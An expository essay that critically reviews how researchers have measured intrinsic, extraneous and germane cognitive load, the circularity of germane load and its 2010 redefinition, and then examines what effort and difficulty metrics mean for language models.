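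Factor analysis can show that students answer three groups of questions differently, but not that the groups correspond to three kinds of load. A questionnaire about a restaurant's food, service and prices would probably also give three factors. The germane items in the 2013 questionnaire are about what students feel they gained, which could depend on whether the lecturer was pleasant or the topic was already partly familiar. Students' scores on these items did not correlate with how much they had learned.

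The same team soon expressed doubts of its own. Leppink, Paas and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of pairs of problems and examples on task performance*, again found three factors, in a language lesson with 108 students and a statistics lecture with 174. Students who reported more intrinsic and extraneous load had lower statistics exam scores. In a further study, the researchers added a question about invested effort to each of the three sets of items. These questions fitted well with the intrinsic and extraneous items and improved the reliability of both scales, but did not fit with the germane items. If the germane items had measured a load on working memory, the effort question should have fitted with them too. Leppink and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire could help separate intrinsic from extraneous load, and that their findings supported the redefinition of germane load.

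### Can students tell the loads apart?

Klepsch and colleagues tested this with 97 students at a German university, who rated 24 short tasks or descriptions of learning situations. Each was meant to be high or low in one type of load. For example, a puzzle about the days of the week had an easy version and one with more steps to keep track of. Text and pictures appeared either together or apart. To vary germane load, the researchers described lessons with or without a prompt to think, such as a teacher pausing every 20 minutes for students to come up with examples.

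About half of the students heard a 30-minute lecture on cognitive load theory and then rated the intrinsic, extraneous and germane load of each task by name. The other students, who knew nothing about the theory, answered seven ordinary questions, such as whether "many things needed to be kept in mind simultaneously". The table shows the average ratings, from 1 to 7, for the load that each task was meant to vary.

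| Load | Untrained: low tasks | Untrained: high tasks | Trained: low tasks | Trained: high tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 4.08 | 1.74 | 4.52 |
| Extraneous | 2.79 | 4.34 | 3.02 | 5.05 |
| Germane | 4.68 | 4.88 | 2.57 | 5.15 |

Untrained students clearly distinguished low from high intrinsic and extraneous load, but their ratings hardly differed for germane load. The trained students did distinguish the germane tasks, and the researchers call their method valid. But these students had just learned which features are supposed to raise each load, had seen examples, and kept a written summary with them as they rated. Someone who knows that prompts to reflect are supposed to raise germane load can give a described lesson a high rating without experiencing any load. The result shows that people can learn the theory's categories in half an hour and apply them, but not whether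 the categories match anything that happens in working memory.

The untrained students' answers also overlapped more than the researchers expected. The seven questions together had an internal consistency of .86, as high as that of the two intrinsic questions alone. This implies an average correlation of roughly .47 between pairs of questions, including pairs meant to measure different loads. It doesn't show that all seven measured the same thing, because internal consistency rises with the number of questions.

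Klepsch's team then wrote nine new questions to replace the germane ones, tried them on 27 people, and kept three that gave different ratings for tasks with and without prompts. The statement that the task "consisted of elements supporting my comprehension" produced by far the largest difference (d = 1.68). Since the team had added such elements to one set of tasks, agreement shows mainly that students had noticed them. This item also fitted poorly with the other two, and the team left it out of their main analysis. The remaining two were about making an effort to see the overall context and wanting to understand everything correctly.

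In a second study, between 65 and 95 students rated each of 17 new tasks. All three scales now distinguished the tasks as intended, with effects of .73 for intrinsic load, .94 for extraneous load and .35 for germane load. This was a fair test of the new questions because they had been chosen using different tasks and ratings. The result supports the view that prompts make students report trying a little harder to understand. Whether this is a third load or simply effort depends on the theory, since the questions would look much the same either way.

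### The pooled evidence

The meta-analysis by Krieglstein and colleagues combined 67 experiments on multimedia learning, with 7,413 participants. It covered the questionnaires by the teams of Eysink, Leppink (both versions) and Klepsch. Reliability was good, with a pooled internal consistency of .82 for intrinsic load, .77 for extraneous load and .86 for germane load, all above the usual minimum of .70.

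Germane load, the most disputed of the three, had the most consistent scale. Its consistency reached .91 in the 2013 questionnaire, a level at which some specialists suspect that the items repeat one question in different words. Published values may also be too high, because researchers who find that a scale is inconsistent are less likely to report that result or to get the study published.

The correlations between the loads are less reassuring:

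| Questionnaire | Intrinsic and extraneous | Extraneous and germane | Intrinsic and germane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leppink, 2013 | .30 | −.19 | −.09 |
| Leppink, 2014 | .35 | −.33 | −.25 |
| Klepsch, 2017 | .40 | −.14 | .24 |
| Eysink, 2009 | .53 | .60 | .51 |

Intrinsic and extraneous load rise together in every questionnaire. Krieglstein and colleagues take this as a sign of poor discriminant validity and suggest that learners cannot fully separate the two. That may be somewhat too severe. Measurement error lowers correlations, but even after a standard correction for it, the correlation is only about .37 for the 2013 questionnaire and .51 for the 2017 one. Two scales that measured exactly the same thing would have a corrected correlation close to 1. Some of the overlap may also be real, as the example of biochemical processes showed.

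The problem is worse for germane load, whose relation to intrinsic load changes sign from one questionnaire to the next. In the 2013 version the correlation is not significantly different from zero. The 2014 figures come from only two experiments, and the studies used different lessons, so some variation is expected. But the signs fit the wording of the questions. Where germane load means difficulty in understanding, it rises with the difficulty of the content. Where it means trying to understand, it rises a little, perhaps because harder content takes more effort. Where it means having gained a lot from the lesson, it is unrelated to complexity or falls as complexity increases. The questionnaires seem to measure three different things under one name, and Cierniak's question about concentration may measure a fourth.

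The questionnaires split the same way on how germane load relates to learning. Students who reported more germane load on the 2013 and 2017 questionnaires did slightly better on tests of how well they could apply the material (.17 and .22). Those who reported more on the Eysink questionnaire did slightly worse (−.18), as one would expect if its question measures difficulty.

Ratings of intrinsic and extraneous load both correlated with poorer learning, as the theory predicts, but so would almost any rating of how badly a lesson went. Prior knowledge should distinguish the two better, because intrinsic load depends on it by definition. Yet students with more prior knowledge reported only slightly less intrinsic load (correlations of −.11 in the 2013 questionnaire and −.18 in the 2017 one), and the correlations for extraneous load were almost the same (−.09 and −.16). The theory can explain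 this, since experts may also cope better with a poor layout, but the correlations still don't distinguish the two scales.

Krieglstein and colleagues still conclude that the relations with learning tend to support three loads. They also count the near-zero correlation between intrinsic and germane load in the 2013 questionnaire as evidence for three, because a single underlying load should have produced a positive correlation. But a question about satisfaction with the lecture could also have a near-zero correlation with intrinsic load.

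### Two factors or three

Factor analyses have not settled the number of load types either. The meta-analysis cites two from 2020. Jiang and Kalyuga found that a model with only intrinsic and extraneous load was suitable, while Zavgorodniaia and colleagues found strong support for three factors.

In the second study by Klepsch and colleagues, a model with three related factors had only a slight advantage over one based on the newer theory. They compared models using the AIC, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity, so lower is better. The three-factor model scored 845 and a single-factor model scored 2,185, so the students' answers clearly reflected more than one thing. The newer theory's model, with one factor for extraneous load and a broad one for intrinsic and germane load together, scored 862. It fit about as well on other measures, and its AIC was higher mainly because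 it was more complex. It also had an additional factor for whatever was specific to the intrinsic questions, so even this model allowed intrinsic and germane answers to differ. Klepsch's team wrote that the results gave some support to both theories. They preferred three scales for practical reasons, because a researcher who adds prompts to a lesson will want to know whether students responded to them.

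This is a reasonable argument for keeping the questions. It holds even if germane load is not a load, because a researcher could ask the same questions and call them questions about effort.

### How far the attempt failed

"Failed" is too strong a word for the attempts to measure intrinsic and extraneous load. Untrained students gave higher ratings to complex tasks and to badly designed ones, roughly as the researchers had planned, and the two loads are distinct in all the factor analyses described above. Experiments add some support. In *Pupil dilation as cognitive load measure in instructional videos*, Rodemer, Karch and Bernholt added moving signals to chemistry videos to direct students' attention. Students reported less extraneous load than with static signals or none, while their ratings of intrinsic load did not change. The theory predicts this single dissociation for a change in presentation,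 although finding no change in intrinsic load does not show that there was none.

The meta-analysis cites a 2021 study by Zu and colleagues in which students' ability to distinguish intrinsic from extraneous load depended on their prior knowledge. Beginners' ratings may therefore be the hardest to interpret, which would be a problem for anyone who designs lessons for them.

The attempts to measure germane load can fairly be called failures. DeLeeuw and Mayer inferred it from a later test score, and the first questions by Klepsch's team did not detect it in untrained students. The questions that did give usable numbers were about difficulty, perceived benefit or effort. Some of these are worth measuring, but none of the studies showed that the numbers reflected a separate load on working memory.

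The scales also lack the common unit needed to add the three loads together, as the 1998 theory does. When Klepsch and colleagues added up the untrained students' ratings for each task, the totals correlated with a general effort rating at .46 to .85. But on the tasks that varied intrinsic load, the intrinsic ratings alone correlated with it at .47 to .81, so the total predicted general effort hardly any better.

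The most useful evidence would be a full set of nine results from one experiment, including the ratings that should not change. Klepsch's team came close in their first study, where students rated all three loads for every task, but the main results give only the ratings for the load that each task was meant to change. They show that complex tasks raised intrinsic ratings, but not how much those tasks also raised extraneous ratings. The 2025 MEL-TS questionnaire has separate scales for load and effort but does not divide load into three types.

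## How germane load became circular and was redefined

The questionnaires for germane load measured difficulty, perceived benefit or effort, depending on who wrote them. Better questions might have helped, but the concept itself was part of the problem. Researchers often could recognise germane load only by checking whether students had learned, and they then used germane load to explain the learning. This circular reasoning goes back to some experiments on varied practice.

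### Varied practice and the transfer paradox

People who practise a skill on varied problems are often better at handling new ones, an ability psychologists call transfer. In studies that Sweller and colleagues reviewed in 1998, students learned to find faults in a computer simulation of an alcohol distillery. Some finished every problem of one kind before starting the next kind. Others got the problems in random order, which makes practice harder because the skills for one problem interfere with those for the problems around it.

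Van Merrienboer, de Croock and Jelsma (1997), in *The transfer paradox*, found that random order made students perform worse during practice. It did not change how many retention problems they solved afterwards, but it improved transfer.

Results like these were awkward for cognitive load theory. Most of its evidence suggested that extra load during practice harms learning, but here load and transfer had increased together. Sweller and colleagues resolved the conflict by proposing that the extra load was part of learning, and so was germane rather than extraneous. They argued that varied problems help students work out how widely a schema applies, which takes deliberate thought.

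That was a reasonable hypothesis, but the ratings showed only that total load had risen. The only evidence that the increase was germane was the improvement in transfer. If transfer had got worse, the same increase would have counted as extraneous.

Another distillery study soon weakened the case. In *High Versus Low Contextual Interference in Simulation-Based Training of Troubleshooting Skills*, de Croock and colleagues (1998) predicted that students who practised in random order would take longer and invest more mental effort than students who practised in blocks, but would later do better, with less effort, on problems quite unlike those they had practised. The random group did take longer, made more wrong diagnoses in practice, and was more accurate on the unfamiliar problems. But as de Jong points out, its ratings of load during practice were no higher than the blocked group's.

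Random practice may still have taken extra work, since students who work longer at the same rated intensity put in more effort in total. But better transfer had now appeared both with and without higher ratings, so the transfer scores themselves were the only evidence for attributing it to extra germane load.

### A label for every result

The 1998 theory made this problem hard to avoid. If intrinsic, extraneous and germane load add up, a rating of total load (L) reflects their sum:

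L = I + E + G

When two groups with the same prior knowledge study the same material, intrinsic load (I) is the same for both in the 1998 theory. The difference between their ratings is therefore

ΔL = ΔE + ΔG

This is one equation with two unknowns. Suppose random practice raises the rating by 1. Germane load may have risen by 1 while extraneous load stayed the same, or germane load may have risen by 3 while extraneous load fell by 2. Or extraneous load may have risen by 1 and germane load not at all. The rating cannot decide between these, so researchers used the learning outcome to decide. An explanation is then available for every combination:

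| Rated load | Learning | Available explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Better | Germane load rose |
| Higher | Worse | Extraneous load rose |
| Unchanged | Better | Germane load replaced extraneous load |
| Unchanged | Worse | Extraneous load replaced germane load |
| Lower | Better | Extraneous load fell |
| Lower | Worse | Germane load fell |

If learning doesn't change, the researcher can say that the students had capacity to spare.

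Any of these explanations could be true in a particular case, but it is a mistake to choose one after seeing the results and then treat those results as support for it. This is circular validation, in which a quantity is identified by the outcome it is supposed to explain. Kalyuga (2011), in *Cognitive Load Theory*, described the circular argument that learning improved because germane load increased, and that the load was germane because learning improved.

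It is reasonable to infer a hidden cause from its effects, as a doctor does when she suspects an infection because a patient has a fever. But the doctor can also order a blood test, which may come back negative. Researchers had no such independent test for germane load.

De Jong collected several cases in which researchers seem to have chosen the type of load after seeing the results. Stull and Mayer found that students who made their own graphic organisers (diagrams of how the ideas in a text fit together) did worse than students who received finished ones. They concluded that making the diagrams had added extraneous load. Yet the theory calls working out how ideas fit together germane, and the students may have found it too demanding.

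Gerjets and Scheiter described a group of students who learned to attend to the structure of problems and took longer over it. They attributed the extra time to building schemas. But this group did worse than another on test problems with the same structure as those it had studied, so Gerjets and Scheiter judged the schema-building to have been extraneous in this case.

Kalyuga had done something similar in 2007, writing that germane load that overloads a learner "could effectively become a form of extraneous load". Under that rule, germane load can never be harmful, because any load that does harm is reclassified as extraneous. De Jong also saw no reason to assume that learning correctly takes more load than learning incorrectly. A student who builds a schema clumsily may well bear more load than one who builds it smoothly.

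A researcher can avoid this circularity by deciding in advance which activities are germane and predicting that they will improve learning. If learning does not improve, the researcher has to accept that the prediction failed rather than relabel the activities.

### Kalyuga's argument against a third load

Kalyuga, who worked with Sweller at the University of New South Wales, concluded in 2011 that the theory should go back to two loads, intrinsic and extraneous. The argument has four main premises:

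- Germane load and intrinsic load have the same definition in effect.
- No experimental result required a third load.
- No study had predicted a result from the concept of germane load.
- Nobody can vary germane load while holding intrinsic load constant.

The claim about definitions is close to de Jong's earlier objection that a student who is working out how the elements of the material relate to each other is already building the schema. This describes much of learning, but perhaps not all of it. A student may follow every line of a worked solution, holding all the elements in mind, and still be unable to do the next problem alone. This student seems to have borne the intrinsic load without building much of a schema.

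Kalyuga answers by looking at a shorter timescale. Working memory holds new information for only a few seconds, so load must change from second to second. Over a whole lesson, explaining each step of a solution looks like an extra activity on top of studying it. Over a few seconds, the student is connecting one step with one principle. Kalyuga assumes that every such connection contributes to some part of a schema, and concludes that no separate operations are left to impose a germane load. No experiment that Kalyuga cites tests this assumption, but the argument does show how hard it would be to sort a student's mental operations into intrinsic and germane ones.

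The theory of the early 1990s could not easily explain why varied practice both raised load and improved transfer. In 2019, Sweller and colleagues wrote that researchers had introduced the distinction between extraneous and germane load because of this and similar findings. The claim that no result required a third load is therefore too strong.

Kalyuga replies that researchers overlooked another explanation, which is that varied examples raise intrinsic load. Students have to compare each example with those before it and work out which features matter, so they have more elements to relate. This explanation works, but it contradicts the 1998 theory as written, which held that designers could not alter intrinsic load. Kalyuga therefore has to tie intrinsic load to the goal of the lesson as well as to the material. Learning to solve one type of problem and learning to recognise that type however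 it is presented are different goals with different loads. So the findings did require some change to the theory, but adding a third type of load was only one option.

A 1994 study is also a counterexample to the claim that nobody had predicted anything from germane load. Paas and Van Merriënboer taught geometry to four groups of students. Two groups solved conventional problems, which the theory associates with high extraneous load, and two studied worked examples, which it associates with low extraneous load. Within each pair, one group had varied problems and the other had similar ones. According to Sweller and colleagues' 1998 account, the prediction was that variety would help students who studied worked examples, because they had capacity left for the germane load, and would harm students who solved problems, because they had none left.

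The two factors did interact. Variety improved transfer after worked examples but not after conventional problems, although the account does not report the predicted harm. The prediction was risky and mostly came true, but it does not depend on calling the extra load germane. Anyone who thinks that variety adds some kind of useful load and that working memory is limited will predict the same interaction. When Sweller and colleagues described the experiment again in 2019, they said that variety raises intrinsic load, and the prediction stayed the same.

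Researchers later turned to techniques meant to impose germane load by getting students to devote working memory to useful activities, as *Optimising worked example instruction* (Paas and van Gog, 2006) described. Kalyuga objects that these techniques mostly came from other research. Varied practice had a precursor in a 1979 study of motor skills, and asking students to explain worked examples to themselves grew out of research on problem solving in the late 1980s. Borrowing techniques doesn't make the theory wrong, but there is a more serious problem, which is that none of the germane load studies seems to have been designed to give a different result if the extra load were intrinsic.

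The remaining claim is that germane load cannot vary alone. A researcher can keep the layout of an algebra lesson constant and make the problems more complex, or keep the problems constant and change the layout. Kalyuga argues that an ordinary rating of total load will then reflect changes in the type of load that was varied. But a prompt to explain a step brings a new principle into working memory, which increases the number of elements there and therefore intrinsic load.

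This follows from Kalyuga's broad definition of intrinsic load, which covers everything a learner has to relate to reach the goal. No experiment could contradict it, so it adds little to the claim about definitions. A researcher can, however, try to change how much effort students make without adding to the lesson. Endres and colleagues tried this by offering a small bonus for correct answers. Two students with the same knowledge can put very different amounts of effort into the same page. The demand on them is the same, so the difference in effort is hard to describe as a third demand alongside the other two.

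### Performing a task and learning from it

In 2007, Wolfgang Schnotz and Christian Kürschner had offered a way to keep germane load separate from intrinsic load. As Kalyuga presents their view, intrinsic load is the minimum processing needed to perform a task, while germane load comes from conscious activity aimed at learning from it, such as applying a learning strategy or searching for a pattern.

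The distinction has intuitive appeal. Most of the students in Sweller's early number puzzles, for example, performed the task without learning its rule. The view also explains why a teacher should choose tasks of moderate difficulty. If a task is too hard to perform, the student fails and learns nothing. If it is very easy, the student succeeds but learns little, except perhaps to do it more automatically. At moderate difficulty, the student has spare capacity for germane load but may not be willing to use it.

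This proposal could also remove the circularity. A researcher could give two groups the same puzzle to solve and ask only one of them to look for a rule as well. The instruction would define the germane activity before anyone saw a test score.

Kalyuga answers that nearly every task in a classroom is a learning task. When a teacher sets 3x = 4, the purpose is for students to discover or practise the rule for such equations, even if nobody tells them so. Sweller, too, originally defined element interactivity in terms of learning, by whether a student could learn one element without learning its relations to others. And the steps a beginner takes to perform a task, such as trial and error, may be quite different from the steps of the solution they are supposed to learn. If so, the load of performing a task is not a minimum to which learning adds more.

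This answer explains the theory's terms well but is less convincing about what students do. The teacher sets 3x = 4 to teach the rule, but a student who wants to finish the homework may get the answer without trying to learn it. Kalyuga accepts that students differ in this way but describes this as a difference in how much working memory they devote to the task.

Kalyuga's two-load theory could also become circular. If varied examples improve transfer, a researcher can say the lesson had a more ambitious goal and therefore a higher intrinsic load. If they don't, the researcher can say the variety was irrelevant to the goal and therefore added extraneous load. To prevent this, researchers have to state the goal and estimate the number of interacting elements before the lesson. Kalyuga calls the existing estimates very rough and asks for better procedures.

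### The redefinition of 2010

Kalyuga did not propose to drop the word "germane" altogether. In 2010 Sweller had redefined germane load as the working memory resources that a learner actually devotes to dealing with intrinsic load. Resources that go to extraneous load are extraneous resources. The theory now has two sums where it used to have one:

total load = intrinsic load + extraneous load

resources devoted = germane resources + extraneous resources

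Kalyuga explains the difference by imagining an ideal, fully engaged learner. Total load is what that learner would need to process everything in the lesson. The resources are what a particular student actually puts in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lesson has an intrinsic load of 5 and an extraneous load of 2. A fully engaged student devotes 5 units to the content and 2 to coping with the layout. A bored student might devote only 4 units in total. The lesson's load does not determine whether that student splits them 3 for the content and 1 for the layout, or 2 for each.

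The new definition matches the older distinction between demand and effort, and it removes the double counting. In the lesson on turning a/b = c into a = cb, seeing why both sides must be multiplied by b is one of the interacting elements, so it contributes to intrinsic load. It is also part of forming the schema, so in the 1998 theory it could count as germane load too and be added to the total twice. Under the new definition it is added to the load once, and the student's attention to it is counted in a separate total.

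Sweller's second change in 2010 was to explain extraneous load by element interactivity too. A bad layout gives the learner more elements to hold in mind at once, such as the position of a label while searching for the matching angle. The two remaining loads can therefore have the same unit, at least in principle. However, the definition does not settle whether an unnecessary element from the layout takes up as much working memory as an element of algebra.

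In a 2011 book, Sweller and others called the term germane cognitive load "probably inappropriate" because the learning materials do not impose this load (quoted in Schmeck, Opfermann and colleagues, 2014, *Measuring cognitive load with subjective rating scales during problem solving*). They suggested speaking of germane resources instead.

Sweller and colleagues still kept the old name when they restated the theory in 2019. They repeated that germane load refers to the resources devoted to intrinsic load, and added that it imposes no load of its own but "redistributes working memory resources" from extraneous activities to useful ones. These two descriptions are not quite consistent, because the first refers to an amount of resources, which could be measured at a given moment, and the second to a change in how resources are used. A student who attends fully to a well-designed page from the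 start devotes a lot of resources to its content but may have nothing to redistribute.

Older wording also survives elsewhere. In *Cognitive-Load Theory*, Paas and van Merriënboer (2020) say that researchers in the field design methods that "substitute productive for unproductive cognitive load". Readers could easily take this to mean that productive load is still a separate kind of load.

### Was the reason for the change a good one?

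In 2019 Sweller and colleagues gave an empirical reason for the redefinition. If germane load replaces extraneous load, removing extraneous load should leave the total load unchanged. They wrote that many studies had found that the total fell.

In the earlier example of a student with a capacity of 10, a better layout lowered extraneous load from 4 to 1. If germane load then rises by 3 to use the freed capacity, the total stays at 10. If the student still reports less load, something is wrong with the theory.

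But the 1998 paper said that teachers could improve a lesson by encouraging students to use their spare capacity for building schemas, such as by asking questions about a worked example. Students who received a clearer page without this encouragement might leave the capacity unused, and their total load would fall. The studies therefore count against the claim that germane load automatically fills freed capacity, which is stronger than what the paper originally claimed.

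The evidence for the fall is also less uniform than this argument suggests. De Jong lists 14 studies in which performance differed but load ratings did not, and several of them include comparisons of this kind. A 2020 systematic review looked at 41 comparisons between pages that separate text from pictures and pages that integrate them. The load measures mostly did not support the idea that integration reduces extraneous load. The reviewers proposed that integrated pages may instead help students allocate germane resources, and discussed how to test this.

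They may be right, but the redefined theory could now account for either result. If learning improves with the better layout, researchers could explain a drop in reported load as a reduction in extraneous load, and unchanged reported load as students moving resources to the content. Unless researchers can observe the resources separately, the new definition allows nearly the same choice of explanations as the old one.

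### The missing measure of resources

Kalyuga thought the redefinition would make separate measures of three loads unnecessary, and researchers indeed no longer have to find a third type of load on a questionnaire. But they have to measure how much working memory a student devotes to the content, which is no easier.

A rating of mental effort comes closest to measuring germane load, but it covers everything the student worked at. A student who spent the lesson searching for labels in a crowded diagram may truthfully report high effort. If the researcher then concludes from a low test score that little of that effort was germane, the reasoning is circular again, because germane load was supposed to explain the score.

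Ratings are also poorly suited to measuring a quantity that changes within seconds. In two experiments, with 168 and 107 students, Schmeck and colleagues gave students six puzzles about days of the week, from "what day is the day after tomorrow?" to one with several conditions to track. Students rated their effort and the difficulty after each puzzle and again at the end. The final ratings were higher than the average of the six earlier ones, and the ratings of the more complex puzzles seemed to predict them best. Ratings of interest and motivation did not differ in this way. A single effort rating after a lesson may therefore mostly reflect the lesson's hardest parts.

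The debate about loads and resources has continued, without much new evidence. Zheng's (2023) conference poster, *Which Is in Play in Working Memory during Complex Learning*, reports two experiments. In the first, germane load was unrelated to performance. In the second, learners with high working memory showed more cognitive resources during complex tasks, and Zheng suggests from this that germane resources, not germane load, determine mental effort. The first result could equally mean that the measure of germane load was poor. The second is close to what one would expect from choosing people with high working memory, who have more capacity but don't necessarily devote more of it to the content.

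### Reasons to keep a separate construct

Researchers still have reason to ask about the learner's own contribution, because a lesson can be well designed and suitably complex and still teach nothing to a student who ignores it. Kalyuga accepts this and says that getting students to engage is a critical issue that cognitive load theory cannot resolve by itself.

Some researchers now distinguish load that learners experience passively from resources that they actively invest. They count intrinsic and extraneous load as passive because both come from the task and its presentation. The idea came partly from a study in which students reported less passive load and more invested effort after training in a learning strategy.

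Opposite changes in the two ratings are better evidence than a rise in one alone, because the training should have moved both in the same direction if they reflected a single quantity. The result is also useful to teachers because it suggests that students can find a task less burdensome and still try harder at it.

However, it supports a separate construct of effort. To call that effort germane, a researcher would also have to show that the students directed it at the content. Students who have just learned a strategy may work hard to carry it out correctly, and some of that work may have little to do with the lesson.

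A measure of germane resources would need to show where students' effort went without using their test scores. Researchers could, for example, ask students to think aloud as they study and count how often they connect a step of the solution with the principle behind it. The researchers would have to write the counting rules before the lesson and apply them without knowing the test results. The measure would be imperfect, because thinking aloud also takes up working memory and misses connections that students make silently. But it could show that a student devoted a great deal of effort to the content and still failed to learn it, which germane load in its original form could never show.

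## What effort, difficulty and deliberation can mean in a language model

Unlike a student, who can study a page closely or skim it, a standard language model puts every token through the same layers. It therefore does about the same amount of arithmetic for "the" as for the last digit of a long calculation, so "this token took more effort" cannot simply mean that the model did more arithmetic on it.

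The amount of arithmetic for each token depends on how much text comes before it, because each layer compares the token with the earlier ones. In a typical model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a token takes roughly 14 billion operations, plus about half a billion for every thousand tokens of preceding text. A token at position 10,000 therefore takes about a third more operations than one at position 1,000, regardless of how easy or hard either token is.

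Tokens vary far more in what they require. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) took correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, written by a model with 72 billion parameters, and had fifteen models of different sizes predict each token from the correct text before it. A model with 0.5 billion parameters predicted 92% to 95% of the tokens. The large model had used as much computation on each of these tokens as on each of the others, although a model less than a hundredth of its size could predict them.

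The small model made each prediction from correct text in which the large model had already taken the hard steps, so these predictions don't show that it could have solved the problems. When it had to write whole answers by itself, its accuracy was 54 percentage points lower than the large model's. A token can be easy to predict and still belong to a hard problem, so researchers who report "difficulty" have to say whether they mean the difficulty of the token or of the problem.

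### Four readings of effort

When someone says that a model put more effort into a problem, they could mean any of four things:

- The computation allotted is what the model may use, as fixed by an effort setting or a limit on tokens.
- The computation performed is the arithmetic the model actually does, which over a whole answer depends mainly on how many tokens it writes.
- The computation that changes the answer is the part without which the answer would have been different.
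- The demand made by the task is what the task requires of a model with a given training.

Paas and Van Merriënboer defined effort as the capacity a person actually allocates, and only the computation a model performs matches that definition. The computation that changes the answer is closer to deliberation. Demand corresponds to what they called mental load, and the computation allotted to the model is more like the time allowed for an exam.

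The computation a model is allotted and the computation it performs can change separately. Many reasoning models have an effort setting, which users can typically set to low, medium or high. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested all three levels on two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. On arithmetic problems, the models wrote almost exactly as many tokens at the high setting as at the low one, although the high setting allotted more computation. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training determines how much of it a model uses. Another possibility is that short arithmetic problems leave little more to write. Similarly, in the study by Endres and colleagues, a cash bonus did not make people try harder at easy problems. Token counts changed more on longer logic tasks, but the change was still small compared with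 the differences between tasks. Other families of models may respond more strongly to the setting.

A model can perform more computation without changing its answer. Suppose it solves an equation in 200 tokens, then uses another 600 to check the solution three times and gives the same answer. Removing the checks would not change the answer in this run, but they might catch a mistake in another. To find out how often the checks change the answer, a researcher would need to compare many runs with and without them.

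Suppose a model has to give one-word answers to two questions of the same length, one asking for the capital of France and the other for the capital of the country where Mozart was born. The model does the same amount of arithmetic on both, but the later layers may matter more on the second, because they need the earlier layers to identify the country before they can produce the city.

Demand can rise while the allotted computation stays fixed, for example when a user sets the same 500-token limit for a two-step problem and a twenty-step one. If the model reaches the limit on the longer problem, its token count will understate what the problem required.

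### Models that vary the computation per token

Some designs spend more arithmetic on some tokens than on others. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them, but this alone does not vary the amount of arithmetic. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the number of experts per token is fixed, every token gets the same amount of expert computation, however hard the token is.

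The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes an exception. Some of the experts in this 560-billion-parameter model return a token's vector unchanged and do no computation, so a token sent to several of them gets less. The model uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, but its designers still set the average, using a controller that adjusts the routing during training to keep it near 27 billion.

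A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly and can stop after fewer loops on some inputs than on others. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) describes a version that varies the number of loops for each token. Some tokens therefore take more computation than others, but the number of loops also depends on the stopping rule. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, compared stopping rules learned in training with simple ones, such as stopping once the top prediction is probable enough. The simple rules often did as well or better. A model that loops six times may therefore have a hard input or a poor stopping rule. The researchers could distinguish the two by forcing the model to answer after each loop, which shows how early it could have stopped.

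### What the common metrics record

Each of the usual metrics needs one of the four readings to justify its name.

| Metric | What it records | Reading it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | Length of the generated text | Computation performed |
| Settling depth | How late in the layers a token's prediction comes close to its final form | Computation that changes the answer |
| Output entropy | How widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens | Demand |
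| Difficulty probe | What a small classifier predicts from hidden states, such as the chance of failure | Demand |
| Count of words such as "wait" | How often the trace contains signs of a change of course | Computation that changes the answer |

Of these measures, token count comes closest to measuring what it is taken to measure, provided it isn't treated as a measure of deliberation. It is a less certain guide to how demanding a task is. Hu and Wang found that token counts rose with human response times in all six of their reasoning tasks, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports no general correspondence on tasks with invented words.

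The other metrics need more justification. Output entropy is high after "My favourite colour is", because many words could follow, but the sentence is not hard to finish. A difficulty probe may have been trained on human ratings or on the model's own failures, which reflect different kinds of difficulty. A model may write "wait" because training rewarded the habit, and then continue with the same reasoning.

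The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) is based on settling depth and gives the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in the last layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls the DTR "a direct measure of inference-time thinking effort". But a standard model runs all its layers on every token, whether the prediction settles early or late. Late settling means that the late layers changed the prediction, and the change might only have been from "so" to "thus".

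In *Multiple Token Divergence*, Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) propose a rival measure of "computational effort". They compare the full model's prediction with that of a small shortcut, which may be a single layer. If the two differ a lot, the researchers infer that the model is using its deeper layers for something the shortcut cannot do. Like settling depth, this measure assumes that effort means computation that changes the answer, but it only shows changes in the next-token prediction.

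The two measures relate to accuracy in opposite ways. In Chen's tests, answers with a higher DTR were mostly more accurate, while Herrmann and colleagues found that correct answers had lower divergence. One of their figure captions reverses this finding, but the text and the main comparison support it. The teams used different models, so the results need not conflict. Still, two measures of one construct should agree, and divergence was not among the six measures that Chen's team compared with DTR.

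Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some models overcomplicate their reasoning and others oversimplify it, so more effort could go with either wrong or right answers. This may be true, but it would fit any result unless someone first establishes which models do which. Accuracy is also a poor test of an effort measure. In Paas and Van Merriënboer's example of two mazes, a person may try harder at the complex maze and still do worse.

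### Cognitive load theory applied to models

Since 2025, several papers have applied the types of load from cognitive load theory to language models. Some vary the task or its presentation, some infer load from what happens inside the model, and some do both.

In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) wrote logic puzzles in which people change their socks, gloves or music according to a list of rules, and the model has to work out, for example, the colour of Brent's socks at the end. They varied intrinsic load by changing the number of people, attributes and conditions, and extraneous load by changing the share of statements about people other than the one in the question. They used the total number of statements as a proxy for germane load. Across the 22 models they tested, the number of statements limited performance most. One model's accuracy fell from 89% to 66% when puzzles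 grew from 20 to 50 statements.

The researchers could set these three numbers independently, but the loads are not independent. In a puzzle with 100 statements, raising the relevant share from 5% to 95% lowers extraneous load by removing 90 distractions, but it also lengthens the solution by raising the number of changes to Brent from 5 to 95. This could explain the U-shaped effect of distractors, with accuracy lowest at intermediate shares. Length is also a poor proxy for germane load, which since 2010 has been defined as what the solver devotes to the content. A puzzle's designer cannot set that by adding statements.

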